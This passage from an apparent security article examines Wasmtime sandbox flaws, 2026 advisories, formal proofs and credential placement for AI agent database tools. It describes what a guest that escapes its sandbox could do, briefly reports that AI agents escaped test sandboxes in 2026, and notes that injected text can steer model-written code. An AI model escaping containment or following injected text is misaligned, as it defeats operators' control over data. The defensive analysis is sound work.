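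WebAssembly also restricts calls. A guest calls functions by number, and the runtime checks the argument types before the guest starts. If the guest chooses a function while running, the compiled code checks that function's type just before the jump. Return addresses are outside the guest's memory, so the guest can't overwrite them. It therefore can't enter db_query partway through and skip the check inside it.

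These rules apply to the WebAssembly program, but the processor runs a translation of it. Wasmtime's two main compilers, which produce this translation, are Cranelift (the default) and the newer Winch. A single wrong instruction from either can break the sandbox. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* describes a 2023 bug in which Cranelift calculated some addresses on x86-64 (the processor type in most PCs and servers) with 35 bits instead of 33. A guest could then reach up to 32 GiB from the start of its memory, while Wasmtime's default settings protected at most 6 GiB.

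### What an escape gives the attacker

The host's memory contains the handle table, the open connections and usually the database passwords. A guest that can write to this memory could add the WRITE right to entry 1, or ignore the table and send SQL over an open connection, which requires no password because the host has already logged in. The guest can also skip the check of the SQL text and the limit of one statement per call, since both are enforced in the host. It can also end a read-only transaction that the host opened.

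The escape also exposes other tools' connections. If the sales-report and stock-correction tools run in the same host process, a hostile sales-report tool that escapes can use the stock-correction tool's inventory connection, which has write access. Giving the sales-report tool a SELECT-only role doesn't prevent this.

Some sandbox flaws do less damage. A flaw that only lets the guest read host memory may reveal a password, but the attacker still needs a way to connect to the database with it. One that only crashes the host makes the tool unavailable, and PostgreSQL rolls back any open transaction when the connection breaks.

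Most of these flaws require a specially written guest program, so a misled agent that passes strange product names to a tool that wasn't written to attack the sandbox is unlikely to trigger one. The risk is greater if the host runs code that a model has just written, because text injected into the model's input can then influence the program. AI agents got out of test sandboxes several times in 2026, so operators can't assume that only human experts will attempt an escape.

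### The advisories of 9 April 2026

In *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09*, Crichton (2026) warned users on 6 April that a release with a critical fix would follow three days later, but gave no details of the flaws. The release fixed 12 flaws, two of them critical.

Wasmtime's developers found 11 of the 12 flaws with tools based on language models, according to *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) from the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime. A user came across the other flaw in ordinary use. Developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego searched for three weeks. Their system used several agents to look for mistakes in the compilers and the runtime, then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw with a working test. It found less after the first week and nothing new after the second.

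One of the critical flaws was in Cranelift on aarch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture used in most phones and some servers. For certain memory accesses, the compiled code checked one address and then used a different one, which is the same kind of mistake as in many gate faults. A guest could use the flaw to read and change any host memory.

However, OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) lists several conditions for this flaw. The guest had to use 64-bit memory, and the operator had to have turned off the protections against Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how processors guess what a program will do next. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* confirms that these protections are on by default and that hosts that had them on were not affected.

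The other critical flaw was in Winch. The compiled code assumed that the upper half of a 64-bit register was zero, which wasn't always true. The developers demonstrated the attack on aarch64, while OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) describes the same problem on x86-64 as theoretical. In the demonstration, the guest could reach up to 32 KiB before the start of its memory or about 4 GiB after it, and related versions of the attack might reach any address in the process.

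Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common choice in production. Nor did either affect hosts with Wasmtime's default settings, whatever the processor, because one required the operator to switch off a protection and the other required choosing Winch. The critical ratings reflect how much damage an escape could do, so an operator has to check a host's settings to find out whether it is at risk.

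The less severe flaws included three more in Winch and one in Cranelift on x86-64. Another could let a new instance read data that an earlier one had left in memory, under an unusual combination of settings. That flaw doesn't allow writes, but it could leak rows from one tool to another on hosts that create a new instance for every question.

#### Three faults in passing strings

Three of the moderate flaws occurred when Wasmtime passed text between components. Suppose the stock-correction tool sends product names to its chart helper, and the two components store text in different encodings. Wasmtime has to read the text from one component's memory, convert it, and write it into the other's. In the affected versions, it made three mistakes:

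- It compared the number of text units with the memory limit, although each unit took up two bytes. It could therefore read past the end of a component's memory.
- It asked the receiving component where to put the text and didn't check the answer. The component could direct the write to an address up to 4 GiB from the start of its memory.
- It didn't properly check whether an address was a multiple of the required number, and a bad one made the host panic.

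A check that confuses units with bytes can accept a string that runs past the end of a component's memory. For example, if a component has 65,536 bytes of memory and passes a string of 400 two-byte units starting at byte 65,000, the faulty check calculates 65,000 + 400 = 65,400 and accepts it. The string actually ends at 65,000 + 800 = 65,800, so the host reads 264 bytes too many.

With default settings, all three faults could only crash the host. If the operator had removed the guard pages and reserved less memory, the unchecked write could have damaged host data or another guest's memory.

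The example host's db_query function must likewise check that p + n ≤ M before it copies SQL text of length n from position p. It must do the addition with more than 32 bits, because in 32-bit arithmetic a position four bytes below 2³² plus a length of eight gives four, which would pass the check. The function must also check the space where the guest wants the rows in the same way.

Wasmtime's developers had tested string passing by fuzzing it with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, but they only checked that valid strings arrived correctly. The Bytecode Alliance believes that fuzzing with invalid strings could have found all three faults. It also had no continuous fuzzing of either compiler on aarch64, because the Google service it relies on doesn't offer those machines. It is unclear whether such fuzzing would have found the aarch64 flaws.

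### Releases since April

*Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026), the notice for the next security release, lists only one, much less serious flaw, rated moderate, which let a guest crash the host by requesting an extremely large table. The 21 May release fixed the truncate flaw, which was a fault in the gate and not a sandbox escape.

October was worse. stack.watch's *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime*, which collects public vulnerability records, lists three more critical flaws under 22 and 23 October. Together with the April flaws, that makes five:

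| Record published | What went wrong | Affected hosts | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Code checked one address and used another | Cranelift on aarch64, with non-default settings | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| 9 April | Code assumed that half a register was zero | Winch, demonstrated on aarch64 | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| 22 October | Runtime didn't check the result type of a callback, so a guest could overwrite part of the host's stack | Hosts that run components with asynchronous callbacks | 48.0.4, 49.0.2 |
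| 23 October | Code for a very large jump table could jump to the wrong place | Cranelift on aarch64 | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 |
| 23 October | Compiler's numbers for intermediate values overflowed | Cranelift on every processor | 36.0.19, 43.0.0 |

The last flaw in the table is the most important for ordinary users because it also affected the default compiler on x86-64. Cranelift numbers the intermediate values in each function. In an extremely large function, a number could become too big for its reserved space, causing the compiler to confuse one value with another. Version 43.0.0, which came out before the April advisories, isn't affected. But the Bytecode Alliance also recommended 36.0.7 and 42.0.2 in April, and both still had the flaw. An operator who followed that advice and stayed on release line 36 didn't have a fix until 36.0.19. Neither compiler record from October lists a fixed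 version in line 24, so operators should move off it.

The jump-table flaw had been in Cranelift since 2020, according to vuln.today's *Wasmtime*. If so, the April search missed it, even though code generation was one of the main things the developers examined. A search may stop finding flaws only because its method can't detect the ones that remain. vuln.today listed both compiler flaws with no known public exploit.

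A guest can also escape without touching host memory. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) gives such a flaw a severity of 8.8. On macOS and older Linux systems, it let a guest with write access to any one directory read and change every file the host process could access. Those files might include a SQLite database or a configuration file with a PostgreSQL account's password. A few days later, stack.watch listed a related flaw in renaming that affected macOS and FreeBSD and also scored 8.8.

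By 13 November, stack.watch had counted 62 Wasmtime vulnerabilities for 2026, compared with 3 for 2025. Most of the recent ones let a guest crash the host or use up its memory. The increase probably comes more from better searching than from worse code, since several of the flaws were years old. The newest records list 36.0.20, 48.0.8, 49.0.5 and 50.0.1 as the fixed versions. Operators can lower the risk by updating quickly, but they can't know how many flaws remain.

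### What proofs can and can't cover

Cranelift translates a program by applying lowering rules, each of which replaces a small pattern of operations with machine instructions. Researchers can check a rule by describing both sides in logic and having a solver search for an input on which they differ. If c is the condition under which the rule applies, the proof has to show that

for every input x, if c(x) is true, then source(x) = machine(x).

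VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues did this for part of Cranelift in *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (2024). Their tool, Crocus, reproduced three known bugs, including the address flaw from 2023, and found two new ones.

The critical Cranelift flaw of April 2026 was in this kind of rule. Version 32.0.0 introduced it by changing the lowering rules, and nobody had updated the formal model to match. The faulty rule tested a number incorrectly, so its condition c(x) was true in some cases where the two sides differed. Once the developers updated the model, verification detected the bug, which language-model tools had already found. In April, the Bytecode Alliance planned to speed up work on automatically verifying every rule change.

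That would catch this kind of mistake before a release. It probably wouldn't have caught the October compiler flaws, because the compiler can mix up its numbering of values or miscalculate the distance of a jump even when each rule is correct.

Two earlier projects proved other parts of the sandbox. Iris-Wasm (Rao, Georges and colleagues, 2023) covers the WebAssembly language itself. It uses a formal version of the WebAssembly 1.0 specification in the proof assistant Coq to prove that unknown, hostile code can affect other modules only through the functions those modules export, which is close to the assumption the gate relies on. The proof applies to a real host only if the runtime and compiler follow the specification exactly. Version 1.0 also predates components and 64-bit memory, which several of the 2026 flaws involved. In 2024, some of the same researchers extended the method to MSWasm,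 a variant of WebAssembly that also protects separate pieces of data within a guest's memory.

WaVe, by Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, also from 2023, covers the host functions. It is a runtime that implements WASI, and its developers gave a machine-checked proof that calls to these functions keep the guest within its own memory and the files and network connections it may use. They measured speeds comparable to those of unverified runtimes. The proof assumes that the compiled guest code stays inside its sandbox and that the operating system behaves as the researchers' model describes. The second assumption matters because the October file flaws depended on how particular operating systems treat a slash at the end of a path.

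The three proofs complement each other, since WaVe assumes correct compiled code and Crocus checks part of the compiler. But an operator can't combine them into a proof for the sales-report host, because they cover different software and different versions of WebAssembly, and none covers db_query, the database driver or the handle table. Proving the whole host correct would require verifying those parts too, and repeating the work after every relevant update.

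### Where to keep the credential

An operator can limit the damage from an escape by choosing which credentials the host process holds. The table compares three arrangements, assuming the attacker gains full control of the process and finds no other useful credentials there.

| Arrangement | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can write | What else must fail before a write |
|---|---|---|---|
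| Write-capable credential in the host process | Everything the account can read | Everything the account can change | Nothing |
| SELECT-only credential in the host process | Everything the role can read | Only what the role's functions and default rights still allow | The database's permissions |
| Separate broker in front of a replica | Whatever the broker agrees to return | Nothing directly | The broker, and then the replica's restrictions or the separation from the primary |

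If the process holds a credential that can write to the database, the no-write guarantee depends entirely on the sandbox and the gate, and one escape is enough to delete the sales table. Operators often end up with this arrangement because the host needs write access for one tool and the developer finds it easiest to use the same account for all of them.

If the credential is SELECT-only, the attacker can send any SQL but has only the role's rights. Those include the right to call any SECURITY DEFINER function the operator has overlooked.

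This arrangement works only if the read-only process holds no stronger credentials. An operator who keeps the stock-correction tool on the same machine should run it in a separate host process under a different operating-system user, so that an escape from one doesn't expose the memory or password files of the other. The read-only process also shouldn't be able to read cloud tokens such as the one in the PocketOS case.

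A broker is a small separate program that holds the database credential and sends queries for the host:

```
guest  ->  host process  ->  broker  ->  replica
           (no database      (SELECT-only
            password)         role)
```

The broker never runs guest code, so a flaw in Wasmtime's compilers doesn't affect it directly. An attacker who escapes the sandbox can send the broker any request the host can send. If the broker accepts only fixed queries such as monthly_sales, the attacker can get the sales figures for any product and month, but no payroll data. If it accepts free-form SQL, the attacker can read everything the broker's role can read on the replica.

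The broker can't rely on the host to identify the calling tool, because an escaped guest controls the host and can impersonate any tool. The broker should instead identify the host process, for example by its operating-system user, and give each process a fixed set of rights. The operator also has to block direct network connections from the host to the primary database, or the guest can bypass the broker.

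A broker is one more program to maintain, and it adds a little time to each query. For an internal tool whose code the company wrote, a separate host process with a SELECT-only role is probably enough. If the host runs programs from strangers, or code that a model writes from untrusted text, the broker is worth the extra work.

### When can failure probabilities be multiplied?

With a SELECT-only role behind the sandbox, a write requires two failures. Let E be the event that a guest escapes in a given year, and D the event that the database's permissions fail to stop a write. It is tempting to multiply their probabilities, but the general rule is

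P(E and D) = P(E) × P(D given E).

This equals P(E) × P(D) only if an escape doesn't make a database failure any more likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that P(E) is 2% and P(D) is 5%. If the failures are independent, the probability of both is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose that in 1% of cases one mistake causes both failures, for example because an administrator has neglected both the runtime's updates and the database's permissions. In the other 99%, the failures are independent, with probabilities chosen so that the totals are still 2% and 5%. These are 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01% for the escape and 0.04 / 0.99 ≈ 4.04% for the database. The probability of both is then

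0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0101 × 0.0404 ≈ 0.0104,

which is slightly more than 1%, or about ten times the first result. Each layer is exactly as reliable as before, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

If the operator knows nothing about how the failures are related, the lowest safe upper limit on the probability that both layers fail is the smaller of their two failure probabilities, here 2%. Van hamme and colleagues use a similar rule when they take the lower of two likelihoods in their risk scores. In the worst case, every escape also gets past the database, and the second layer adds no protection. This happens when the host process holds a write-capable credential, which makes P(D given E) equal to 1.

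Operators can make the failures more independent by removing shared causes. The broker should run under a different user, and preferably on a different machine, with credentials that the host's administrator account can't read. Some dependence will remain, because an attacker skilled enough to escape from Wasmtime is also more likely to find a flaw in the broker. Once somebody publishes a working escape, P(E) may be close to 1 for an unpatched host that runs strangers' code, and the risk of a write is then roughly P(D given E).
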